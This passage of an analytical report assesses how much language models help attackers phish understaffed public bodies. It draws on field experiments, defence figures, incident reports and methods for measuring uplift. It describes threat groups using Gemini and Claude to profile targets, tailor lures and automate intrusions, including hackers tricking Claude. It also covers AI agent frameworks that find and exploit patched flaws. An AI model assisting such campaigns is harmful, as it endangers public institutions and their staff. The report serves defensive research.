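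The formula assumes that each recipient decides whether to click independently of the others. But colleagues share the same training and sometimes warn each other, so clicks cluster in some offices and are rare in others. The formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one click.

A chosen individual is also less safe than the first row suggests, because the attacker can write again. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Its 19,789 employees received one email a month, and on average about 13% of recipients clicked. If every click were independent, about 65% of the staff would have clicked at least once by the end. In fact 56% did, because some people clicked repeatedly. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk somewhat,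 but most people who receive enough phishing will still eventually click.

In a large body, the risk of a breach depends heavily on how many clicks lead to a compromise. Suppose, for illustration, that half of them do. A body of 200 then has a 99.7% chance of at least one compromise with generic emails and a nearly 100% chance with tailored ones. If better defences cut that share to one click in twenty, the chances fall to 44% and 65%, close to the chances of at least one click in an office of ten. Good defences therefore lower the risk a great deal, but they also make the click rate matter again, even in a large institution.

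### Filters and training

A mail filter acts before anyone can click. Filters at two institutions performed very differently. The one in Braunschweig flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. At UC San Diego Health, Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all the simulated phishing emails sent to one group of staff in each of two months, because the security team had made mistakes in the settings meant to let them through.

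The two results probably differ because the emails differed in wording and sender. The San Diego emails were copies of ten messages from a commercial training platform, and Microsoft may well have known the platform's domains. The Braunschweig emails were nearly all different and came from a server that the university had cleared in advance. A criminal's emails would fall in between, because their wording would vary but their server would not be cleared in advance. Neither result measures the share of tailored emails that an ordinary filter would stop.

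A small town hall can buy the same email filter as a hospital, but it also needs someone to maintain the settings. The San Diego team followed the suppliers' instructions and still made mistakes, and it found them because it was running an experiment. Where nobody is responsible for the mail system, the opposite mistake could let real phishing through for years.

Language models might make better filters because they can assess the request in an email as well as its sender. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested several models as detectors, and the best caught well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms. But the test was small, which makes the false-alarm rate hard to measure. Even a detector that flags none of 100 genuine emails could have a false-alarm rate of up to 3%. If each of the town hall's fifty employees received 70 genuine emails a day, a detector with that rate would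 hold back about 100 of them daily. Someone would have to check the held emails to avoid losing messages from residents.

Results from working public offices would settle this, but the available figures mostly show who uses the tools. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026), by the association of state chief information officers and Deloitte, surveyed the security chiefs of all fifty American states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Twenty-three already used generative AI in their security work, and another 21 planned to within a year. One used it to sort alerts automatically. According to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), the Center began a trial with OpenAI in September for state and local governments, many of which have few security staff. None of this shows how much tailored phishing a model catches in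 a real inbox, or how much genuine mail it holds back.

If an email reaches the inbox, the next defence is the recipient's judgment, which employers try to improve with training. The San Diego study is a strong test of this training because it randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds or to none. Staff in the training groups saw a lesson whenever they clicked, while the control group saw only an error page. Training lowered the share who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points across all the emails. In an office of ten, that reduction would cut the chance of at least one click on a tailored email from 67% to about 60%.

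The choice of lure had a far larger effect. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password notice, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Ho and colleagues also found that staff who had recently completed their compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier.

The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but this may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues think this is not the whole explanation, because finishing a static lesson brought no such benefit. For a town hall with one technician, a training programme that removes fewer than two clicks in a hundred is a poor use of time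 if the login system still accepts a password alone.

### After the password

In the American university simulations that Hydari and colleagues studied, the credential-entry rate was 3.0% in the campaigns that measured it, about a quarter of the overall click rate. A multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a phone code, can make stolen passwords useless unless the fake page passes the code on. Some hardware tokens prevent that by checking the site's address and not responding to an imitation.

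Czybik and colleagues recommend technical controls such as multi-factor login as the most reliable protection against phishing, but their trial did not measure how well any of them worked. Their reasoning is still sound. Someone has to enrol every employee, replace lost tokens and find forgotten accounts, but once that is done, the login check works at any hour without anyone watching. For a thinly staffed body, that is a large advantage over defences that need a quick human response.

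Reporting depends much more on the number of staff. If one recipient reports an email early, the security team can delete the other copies and block the link before more people click. Staff at the American university reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, the formula used for clicks gives a 94% chance that at least one of fifty recipients reports an email, but only a 44% chance with ten recipients. A small office is therefore less likely to receive a warning, even if its staff are as alert as those in a larger one.

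Reporting also depends partly on personal habit. People at the university who had reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. An office of ten without such a person has only about a one-in-three chance that anyone will report an email.

Tailoring phishing emails makes each report from staff less useful. If fifty people receive identical emails, the security team can use one report to find them all, but if a model has written fifty different emails, the team has to search for something they share, such as the sender's name or domain. A trained analyst does this routinely, but an office manager may not know that the search is possible.

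Then someone has to lock the account. If the only person who can disable the clerk's account works office hours, an attacker who logs in on Friday evening may keep access until Monday. A week has 168 hours, so having one person on watch at all times takes at least 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A town hall with fifty employees cannot spare that many. The practical alternatives are a shared monitoring centre or software that locks accounts automatically.

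Shared monitoring also causes delays. One state security chief told NASCIO and Deloitte that analysts still had to get approval from local governments for some measures. The same person wanted software to act first and people to review it afterwards, saying, "We can no longer wait for approval from an entity to take action." Software that acts first will sometimes lock out a clerk who has done nothing wrong, perhaps on the day of a council meeting.

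If the intruder stays in, the damage depends on what the account can reach. Czybik and colleagues recommend dividing networks into separate parts and giving each employee only the access the job requires. Both take planning, and old systems make them harder. In the state survey, 65% of security chiefs named outdated infrastructure as one of their five main obstacles. A local break-in can also spread to higher levels of government, for example where counties administer a state's benefits system. Dividing networks also limits intruders who get in without an employee clicking anything.

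Recovery requires backups that the intruder could not reach and someone who has practised restoring them. Even states buy outside help, and the share that outsource at least part of their incident response rose from 27% in 2022 to 65% in 2026. A town hall without such a contract has to find a specialist firm while its systems are down.

### Staff, budgets and the loss of shared help

States are the best-resourced of these institutions, but their security budgets have tightened. In the survey, which began in late October 2025, 16% of the security chiefs reported a budget cut, compared with none in 2024. Some 41% listed inadequate staffing among their top five obstacles, and only 22% thought their staff had the necessary skills, down from 47% two years earlier.

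The problem seems to be money more than a lack of applicants. The share of officials who named a shortage of available security professionals fell from 50% in 2022 to 22%, and NASCIO and Deloitte suggest that states now struggle to pay for enough posts. These officials have budgets to defend, so their answers may be somewhat gloomy, but they had the same incentive in 2024, when none of them reported a cut.

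Local governments have fewer resources. Center for Internet Security's *New MS-ISAC Report Reveals Growing Cyber Threats to Local Infrastructure* (2025) reports that 68% of state, local, tribal and territorial bodies cannot afford their main security priorities. Many spend less than $100,000 a year on security and some have no security budget, according to Help Net Security's *Local governments struggle to defend critical infrastructure as threats grow*, which covers the same report. That sum might pay for one experienced specialist, or cover about a quarter of the cost of round-the-clock monitoring. The Center was campaigning for federal money at the time, but the state security chiefs, who had no stake in the campaign's figures, also doubted local defences. None was "very confident" in local governments' security practices, and 43% were "not very confident".

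Small public bodies used to partly make up for thin staffing through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the Center for Internet Security runs. MS-ISAC alerts members when one of them discovers a new attack. It also offers monitoring and a service that blocks harmful web domains, which can stop a phishing page from loading after someone clicks. Membership was free for more than twenty years because the federal government paid for it.

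In March 2025, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cut $10 million from MS-ISAC's budget, about half the total, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The remaining federal money ended that September, and MS-ISAC began to charge fees. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that membership fell 70%, from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026. More than half of the remaining members belong because their states, fifteen in all, pay for all their local bodies. By November, sixteen states did so.

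The 70% probably overstates the loss of protection. MS-ISAC still collects data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, and both numbers have fallen only slightly. Many of the departing members must have used few of its services. Kentucky left because it judged the membership poor value for money. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost their shared view of current threats. Former members also lose the alerts, which were most useful to places with no one to gather such information.

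The share of states that involve MS-ISAC when they respond to an incident fell from 57% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and the share that turn to Homeland Security fell from 41% to 25%. NASCIO and Deloitte link the change to federal cuts to funding and staff.

CISA says it has replaced the old arrangement, not abandoned local governments. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) quotes the agency as having "transitioned to a new model" of grants and free services. But FEMA, which runs the grants, confirmed in July that members could not use them for membership fees that include security services, only to buy such services individually, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The Center for Internet Security has since announced, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*,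 that grants can pay for membership after all. In November, state technology leaders were still asking Congress to renew the grant programme, StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports.

### Clicking more and containing less

People often say that understaffed institutions are more vulnerable to phishing. This could mean that their employees click more often or that a click does more damage, and the two claims need different evidence.

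The evidence that employees click more when their institution is short of staff is indirect. Czybik and colleagues cite a trial by Weinz and colleagues on 36,699 people, in which click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies. But a small company is not necessarily short of staff, and click rates depend so much on the lure that they are hard to compare across trials. Hydari and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that multitasking and a heavy mental load make people worse at detecting phishing, and a clerk covering for two vacant posts may well be working under both conditions.

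A shortage of security staff leaves a planning clerk with no specialist to ask about a suspicious email, though in a small building she may be able to walk down the corridor and ask the supposed sender. The shortage does not make her any busier. A heavier workload of her own could make her click more, but figures on security budgets don't measure that workload.

The claim that understaffed bodies are worse at containing the damage from a click has a much clearer mechanism. A report of a suspicious email helps only if somebody reads it, and a compromised account stays open until someone or something locks it. The available figures cover budgets and skills, but not results such as how long well-staffed and thinly staffed bodies take to lock an account after the first click.

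The Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025) comes a little closer, rating the maturity of public bodies' security programmes on a scale from 1 to 7. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that organisations that took part in a support effort for three years raised their overall maturity by 19.2%. Organisations that stay for three years are probably the more committed ones, and a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer breaches. Even these data may become scarcer, because recipients of the federal grants no longer have to complete the review.

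I find the claim about containment much more convincing, and it is enough to make language models a bigger problem for these institutions. At the town hall, tailoring the emails adds about 2.3 clicks each time an attacker writes to all fifty employees. If one click in twenty leads to a compromise, those clicks add about one compromise for every nine campaigns. If nobody is there to respond and one click in four leads to a compromise, they add more than one for every two campaigns, even though the emails are the same and the staff are no more gullible.

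## What incident reports show about attacks on governments

Attackers don't publish their click rates, so the public learns about their use of language models from the companies that run the models, security firms that investigate break-ins, and government warnings. These sources leave little doubt that spies and criminals use models to research targets and write phishing emails, but they don't show that the emails work better as a result. The recent phishing campaigns with the strongest evidence of AI use have no reported victims. The clearest account of a break-in comes from another recent campaign, in which no AI use was reported.

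### A scale for reading incidents

An incident counts as evidence of uplift only if someone establishes that the attacker used a model, that the attack succeeded, and that it would have failed without the model.

Evidence of AI use comes in three grades. It is logged if the company that runs the model saw the attacker's requests in its own records. It is inferred if investigators concluded from the emails, code or tools alone that the attacker used a model. It is asserted if a source says that attackers used AI without explaining how it knows. Logs are the best evidence because they record what the attacker asked the model to do.

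Claims of success need the same care as in the experiments, because many reports say only that attackers "targeted" somebody.

The hardest part is comparing the attack with one made without the model. Suppose the planning clerk at the invented town hall enters her password after reading an email that a model wrote, and the provider has a record of the attacker's request. The model may still have made no difference, because she might have fallen for the parcel message too. Even in the Braunschweig trial, tailoring accounted for fewer than half of the clicks on the tailored emails.

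The table covers AI use and success for seven cases. Most of the names are labels that security companies give to groups whose members they can't identify.

| Case | Targets | Evidence of AI use | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 | Ukraine and the defence sector | Logged | None |
| APT42 | Organisations and people of interest to Iran | Logged | None |
| UAT-11985 | People at Taiwanese research institutes | Inferred from wording | None |
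| Fake senior US officials | Officials, their relatives and contacts | Asserted | No figures |
| TA419 | American AI policy experts | None reported | None |
| Cold Relic | Two American organisations | None reported | Both compromised |
| ARTEX and similar tools | American public bodies, among others | Inferred from tools | "Numerous" incidents |

Only the last case combines good evidence of AI use with official confirmation of real incidents, and it concerns automated hacking, not phishing.

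### What the model providers saw

Google has published some of the most detailed logged cases. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how the group UNC6418 used Gemini, Google's model, to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, the group sent phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Published cases seldom link the use of a model so directly to a real attack. But the group used Gemini to find addresses, which attackers also do with a search engine, and Google doesn't say whether the phishing succeeded.

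APT42, which works for the Iranian government, used Gemini for more of the work of tailoring messages to a target. It supplied a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to engage. It also used the model to translate and to explain unfamiliar phrases. This is close to what Hazell demonstrated on British MPs in 2023.

Other groups mostly did research. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as recruiters, looked up technical jobs and salaries at defence companies. Temp.HEX, a group based in China, compiled information on people in Pakistan. Google saw no direct targeting as a result of this research, but the group later went after similar targets in Pakistan.

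Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that models improve phishing because they remove the bad grammar and cultural slips that used to give it away. This is expert opinion, since Google gives no success rates from before and after attackers began using models. It is plausible, especially for attackers writing in a foreign language, and Google's analysts see a great many attacks. In the same edition, Google says that state groups had not yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

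The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers asking models to work out who reports to whom at large companies, particularly in finance, internal security and human resources. An attacker needs less of this help against a town hall, because it publishes its staff list.

By November, Google was paying more attention to automation. The latest edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers' use of AI has crossed "a significant threshold". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers have begun to let AI agents carry out whole stages of live break-ins. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers also used AI to analyse stolen information and impersonate recruiters. Fake recruiters' messages are a form of spear-phishing,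 but this is again evidence only that hackers use AI, not that it makes their messages more effective.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), which lists tailored and polished lures among attackers' uses of AI, has the same problem. Microsoft says that preparatory research with AI improves the "scale and precision" of North Korean groups' approaches. Its supporting examples, such as studying job advertisements for the right vocabulary, show how carefully the groups prepare but not how many more people they deceive.

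Anthropic's best-known disclosure describes a case in which its model, Claude, helped mainly with hacking rather than persuasion. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, summarises it as Chinese hackers tricking Claude into automating operations against American companies and critical infrastructure. Anthropic said in November 2025 that the hackers had targeted about thirty organisations, including government agencies, and had broken into a small number. The case has both logs of Claude's use and successful break-ins. FDD adds that OpenAI and Microsoft have also warned of states automating hacking tasks.

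### Judging by the wording

Investigators without access to a provider's logs have to work from what the attacker left behind. In mid-2026, the security firm Cisco Talos found a campaign against people at Taiwanese research institutes (Chen, 2026, *UAT-11985*). The emails came from invented employees of real institutions and invited recipients to real or plausible public events. One recipient checked with the institutions, and none could confirm that the senders worked there.

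Chen infers AI use from the writing. Three emails on different geopolitical subjects had almost the same structure, including a grand but vague opening and a passage adapted to the recipient. Talos calls this strong evidence of AI assistance, though it says it can't be certain a model wrote the emails in full.

The evidence seems weaker than that. A person with a template and a list of names would also produce emails with the same structure, and academic invitations had grand, vague openings long before ChatGPT. Judging emails by style is also biased towards detecting clumsy machine writing. A model's best emails pass for human work, so this method will tend to miss the cases in which the model helped most.

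Code can be better evidence than prose that an attacker used a language model. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded with high confidence that a model had helped criminals find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Their program was full of textbook-style explanations, which hackers seldom write for themselves, and included an invented severity score for the flaw, which is a typical model error. Google did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini, so it could not use its own logs to confirm that a model was involved.

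### Impostors with AI voices

The best-known American warning about AI and public officials is mainly about AI-generated voices. In *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI says that since at least 2023, impostors have posed as White House and cabinet officials, senior state officials and members of Congress. They sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages to targets including officials' relatives and acquaintances. The FBI had said in an earlier warning, in May 2025, that many of the targets were current or former senior officials.

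In its May warning, the FBI dated the start of the campaign to April 2025. By December, it had revised that date to more than a year earlier, which suggests that such campaigns can run for a long time before anyone connects the incidents.

The FBI does not explain in either warning how it established that AI generated the voices, or say how many people the impostors deceived. A voice-cloning program is a different tool from a language model. The FBI's sample text message is one line proposing a call on Signal, which is easy to write without a model. A language model could help afterwards, when the impostor has to discuss trade or security policy with someone who knows the subject, but the FBI does not report that any impostor used one.

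Cloned voices may well make a large difference, because few criminals can imitate a cabinet secretary without help. The email experiments can't measure that difference.

### Three campaigns that did not depend on AI

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a campaign in which the China-aligned group TA419 sought access to the accounts of American AI policy experts. Two articles describe the group's methods, Otto's *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (2026) and Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026), and neither mentions any use of AI by the attackers. The campaign is easy to mistake for an AI attack because AI was its subject, and the title of the security firm's report makes the mistake easier.

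In July 2026, TA419 sent emails posing as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The emails invited experts to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a report on export controls. In February, the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee. Its first messages were harmless, and only people who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft login page. The page could capture a victim's logged-in session even if they logged in with a code from their phone.

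Otto reports that Proofpoint did not identify any victims or say whether TA419 had compromised any accounts. Because neither AI use nor success has been established, the campaign is not evidence of uplift. TA419 may have used a model without anyone noticing. But a state-aligned group that wants only a few accounts has the resources to do the work by hand, so a model would not change much.

Cold Relic, also known as ColdRiver, the FSB-linked Russian group that targeted British MPs, did succeed against two organisations. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the group took over an administrator's account at an American organisation in late 2025 and downloaded the staff directories and the entire cloud drive. This year the group used the stolen information to pose as one of the organisation's employees and contacted someone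 at a second organisation through an encrypted messaging app. After some conversation it sent links to documents on the topic they had been discussing, and it eventually got into an account there.

Antoniuk's account does not mention AI. The deception worked because the attackers had inside information and were patient. A language model can't find such information on the public web, but Carlini and colleagues showed that it can cheaply search a stolen mailbox for it. A break-in at a neighbouring council may therefore do more than a better model to make the next phishing email to a town hall convincing.

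DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Russian hackers can steal government emails without victims clicking a link* that Laundry Bear, another group linked to Russia, compromised more than ten Western organisations with emails that could trigger an attack when the recipient viewed or previewed them. Recipients could have their email stolen even if they clicked no links. Better-written messages would hardly have helped the attackers, because the hard part was exploiting the software.

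Models may also help attackers exploit software flaws. Attackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Google figures reported by Markovic. If attacks through software become easier, phishing may matter less, even if models become more persuasive.

### AI attack tools in government networks

The strongest official statements about AI attacks on public bodies came in the first week of December 2026. On 1 December, CISA said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal, state and local bodies. Agentic offensive frameworks are programs, such as ARTEX, in which language-model agents carry out stages of a hacking attempt. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany published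 similar alerts.

On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted government and law enforcement, among others, since October. The warning did not name the agencies or the attackers, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI had already said in a November alert that attackers had used ARTEX against governments and companies since August.

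The evidence of AI use is good here because CISA names the tools. Markovic reports that Google found similar evidence on a server that an attacker had left exposed. The server held data stolen from victims and a framework connected to several language models. The framework compared web applications before and after security updates to find the flaw that each update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on it. This is almost as good as a provider's log as evidence of AI use, and the stolen data also shows that the attacker had victims.

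None of this is evidence that models write better phishing, because the frameworks look for weak passwords and unpatched systems. Headlines about AI attacks on government agencies can suggest otherwise. CISA says the frameworks leave attackers' techniques unchanged but let them attack more organisations, faster. Cheap tailored email may have the same effect on phishing.

### What official assessments rest on

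Governments also publish general judgements about how much AI helps attackers. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, finds that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks, partly by making high-quality phishing content possible. In one of its examples, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor login, so the case is better evidence of neglected defences than of persuasive writing.

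GAO took its examples from industry reporting, so its assessment is a useful summary of what security companies say, but it doesn't independently confirm their claims.

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would improve phishing most for less-skilled criminals, hackers for hire and activists, who started from a low base, and less for capable states. In a later outlook to 2027, it expected AI to keep making parts of a cyberattack more effective and efficient. The Centre draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources, so it may know things that companies don't publish, but outsiders can't check that information.

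The Centre's grading fits the experiments. Models barely outperformed skilled writers, if at all, and a foreign intelligence service is more likely than a petty criminal to employ such writers. But the grades are broad categories of expert judgement, so "significant uplift" can't be converted into extra clicks per hundred emails.

### Why incident counts cannot give an uplift figure

With so many incidents on record, it is tempting to estimate uplift by counting them. Expressed as a ratio, the figure would be

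uplift = (successes with AI ÷ attempts with AI) ÷ (successes without AI ÷ attempts without AI)

Incident reports cover some successful attacks and almost none of the failed ones, so on their own they can't show whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed. Suppose a national agency learns of 100 successful phishing attacks on town halls in a year, out of 1,000 attempts, and establishes that the attackers used AI in 40 of the 100. Its records would be the same whether 200 or 800 of the attempts used AI. If 200 did, the attempts with AI succeeded 20% of the time and the others 7.5%. If 800 did, the attempts with AI succeeded 5% of the time and the others 30%.

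Most attempts leave no trace because a filter stops the email or the recipient deletes it. Reports often omit even the number of successful attacks. In *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Greig (2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the AI tools had affected.

Attacks without AI may also be disappearing. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that attackers' operations have benefited from AI. If every attacker uses it, there are no current attacks without AI to compare against. A comparison with incidents from before 2023 could not separate the effect of models from every other change in attackers, defences and reporting.

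The FBI's crime statistics can mislead about how much AI helps criminals. For 2025, the bureau recorded 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to MeriTalk. FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* puts the totals for all cybercrime at just over one million complaints and more than $20 billion in losses. The average loss was therefore about $40,000 in the AI complaints and about $20,000 overall. This difference doesn't show that AI doubles a criminal's takings, because a complaint can count as an AI case only if somebody recognises the AI, and criminals may reserve fake videos of celebrities for the frauds that already pay best.

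Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) reports that complaints about criminals posing as government officials rose from about 17,300 in 2024 to nearly 32,500 in 2025, and losses rose from about $405 million to $797 million. The average loss barely changed, from about $23,400 to $24,500. These figures are consistent with a large increase in attempts with no improvement in quality, but also with more victims coming forward. These frauds mostly use officials' names to cheat the public, so they are weak evidence of how easily officials themselves are deceived.

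Disclosure is selective as well. Google can report only the misuse it detects, and it usually describes accounts it has already closed. A provider that publishes many cases may have more misuse than its competitors or may be better at finding it. Microsoft warns that its examples don't cover every technique or attacker it has observed. Security firms have a commercial incentive to describe alarming attacks, and victims often have good reasons to keep quiet.

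Some misuse of commercial models is hard to trace to one attacker. The Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that register accounts automatically and resell anonymous access, so a single campaign may be spread across many accounts. Some criminal products advertised as independent models actually rely on commercial ones, so the providers of those commercial models can see some activity they would otherwise miss.

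Providers can't see what attackers do with models on their own computers, so a criminal who ran open-weight models, as the Berlin group did, would leave nothing in the logs of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The exposed server that Google found was connected to both commercial and local models, so any one provider would have seen only part of the operation. If providers later report fewer phishing requests, their safeguards may be working, or attackers may have moved to models that nobody monitors.

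## How uplift should be measured

Experiments are needed to measure how much a language model helps an attacker, because incident counts cannot show it. The result depends heavily on what the experimenters compare. The same clicks in the Braunschweig experiment can be used to show that the models did less than half as well as a person, or that they produced clicks at about a hundredth of the cost.

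Researchers disagree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 recommendations for trials that randomly give some people access to AI, and it finds that leading organisations' definitions of uplift contradict one another. RAND counts any improvement in human performance. Britain's AI Security Institute looks at harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used the word for changes from one version of a model to the next.

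### Four meanings of uplift

| Uplift | What it compares | Evidence for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | One email by the model and one by the alternative | Several field experiments |
| Per attacker | The same person's results with and without the model | None with real recipients |
| Per campaign | What the same time or money buys with and without the model | Calculations from field data |
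| Per model | A new model and the models attackers already have | No direct test in the main field experiments |

A town hall's security officer needs uplift measured per message to know how often a tailored email will fool the staff. The police need it measured per campaign to estimate how many more attacks criminals can afford. A developer with a new model needs it measured per model.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) separates capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. A model that writes phishing emails for three cents each mainly gives a skilled con artist throughput uplift, but it may give capability uplift to someone who writes poor English.

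The field experiments compared emails rather than the people sending them, so they did not measure uplift per attacker. Amazon researchers measured something similar for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They had non-experts plan simulated attacks. One group had only ordinary internet search, another had a model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them, and the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans.

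The design separates help with making a plan from help with improving one, a distinction that would be just as useful for phishing emails. But nobody in the study revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come partly from the extra day's work. A phishing trial could avoid this problem by having another group revise its emails with only a search engine.

### Equal time and equal money

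In Braunschweig, 10.4% of the emails that the models tailored drew a click, compared with 24.2% of those a researcher tailored by hand. The models' click rate per message was 0.43 times the researcher's, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.62.

The comparison changes if both sides get the same amount of time. The researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes, or 42,000 seconds, for 100 emails. The models took 45.3 seconds per email, so in the same time they could write

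42,000 / 45.3 = 927 emails

Of the 3,310 model-tailored emails sent, 330 (9.97%) drew a click. At that rate, 927 emails would bring 92 clicks, while the researcher's 100 emails brought 24. The ratio is 3.8, with an interval of 2.7 to 5.5.

To compare costs, the researcher's time needs a price. At an assumed $60 an hour, the cost per click is

by hand: 11.67 hours × $60 / 24 clicks = $29

by model: ($120 / 4,010 emails) / 0.0997 = $0.30

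Both calculations count all emails sent, because an attacker also pays for those that bounce. By this measure, clicks on the models' emails are 97 times cheaper.

These advantages depend on having enough people to write to. The equal-time figure requires 927 targets with public information, and spending the researcher's whole $700 on model-written emails would require more than 23,000 targets. At a town hall with fifty employees, the researcher could write to everyone in under six hours and expect 12 clicks, while the models would finish in 38 minutes and get five. An attacker who cares only about that town hall and has a day would get more clicks by writing by hand. With 11 hours and 40 minutes available, the models get more clicks only when there are more than about 240 targets.

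The 30 cents also excludes the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120. With that included, the models would become cheaper per click than the researcher only after about 5,600 emails. A coding agent could now do much of the building, so the cost is probably much lower. The 30 cents excludes supervision too. If someone had to watch the machine for its whole 50.5-hour run at $60 an hour, each click would cost nearly $8.

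Whoever writes the emails, the attacker also has to pay for domains, a fake login page and the work of using stolen passwords. Suppose these add $300 for every hundred emails. A hundred hand-written emails then cost $1,000 in total, or $42 a click, and a hundred model-written ones cost $303, or $30 a click. Including these costs shrinks the model's advantage in cost per click from 97-fold to 1.4-fold. Making the writing even cheaper would hardly help the attacker, because it accounts for only $3 of the $303.

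Many criminals would otherwise send generic emails, which cost almost nothing to write. Among comparable people in Braunschweig, tailoring raised clicks from 5.3% to 10.0% of emails sent. At three cents an email, each additional click cost about 65 cents. That is worth paying if the attacker has run out of new addresses, but if millions remain, sending them generic emails is a cheaper way to get clicks.

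### Which outcome, and compared with what

Clicks are easy to count, but credential entry is closer to what most attackers want. One email's lead over another in clicks can shrink by that stage, as it did among supervisors in the experiment by Bethany and colleagues. Trials can measure credential entry without storing passwords by recording only that someone typed into the page.

Compromise depends on the login system as well as the email, so an institution judging its own risk should measure compromise rates. But two institutions with different login systems could get very different rates from the same model. No responsible trial would allow real harm, such as stolen money or leaked case files, so researchers have to estimate harm from the earlier steps.

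The choice of baseline matters just as much. Trials should compare the model with what the attacker would otherwise use, such as generic mail for a criminal or a skilled writer for an intelligence service. A comparison with older models isolates what a new model adds, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, warn that relying on it can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. If each of ten successive models did 10% better than the one before, no single release would look alarming, yet the tenth would do 2.6 times as well as the starting point. A series of trials should therefore compare each new model with both a fixed baseline, such as the same set of generic emails, and the best model already available.

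The baseline also has to be something a real attacker might use. Gupta and colleagues compared the model with a traditional search engine, which they used to represent public tools. The comparison was clean, but fewer criminals rely on search engines alone now that more than a billion people use AI.

The 2026 guidelines include a sentence template that requires researchers to state all these choices. For Braunschweig, it would read roughly: "Among university employees with public information about them, sending an email tailored by small models, rather than a generic email, raised the share who clicked over two weeks by an estimated 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 6.7)." This wording makes clear that the finding does not cover all AI, all phishing or members of parliament.

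### Lessons from the biology laboratory

Some of the most useful experience with uplift trials comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use leading language models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

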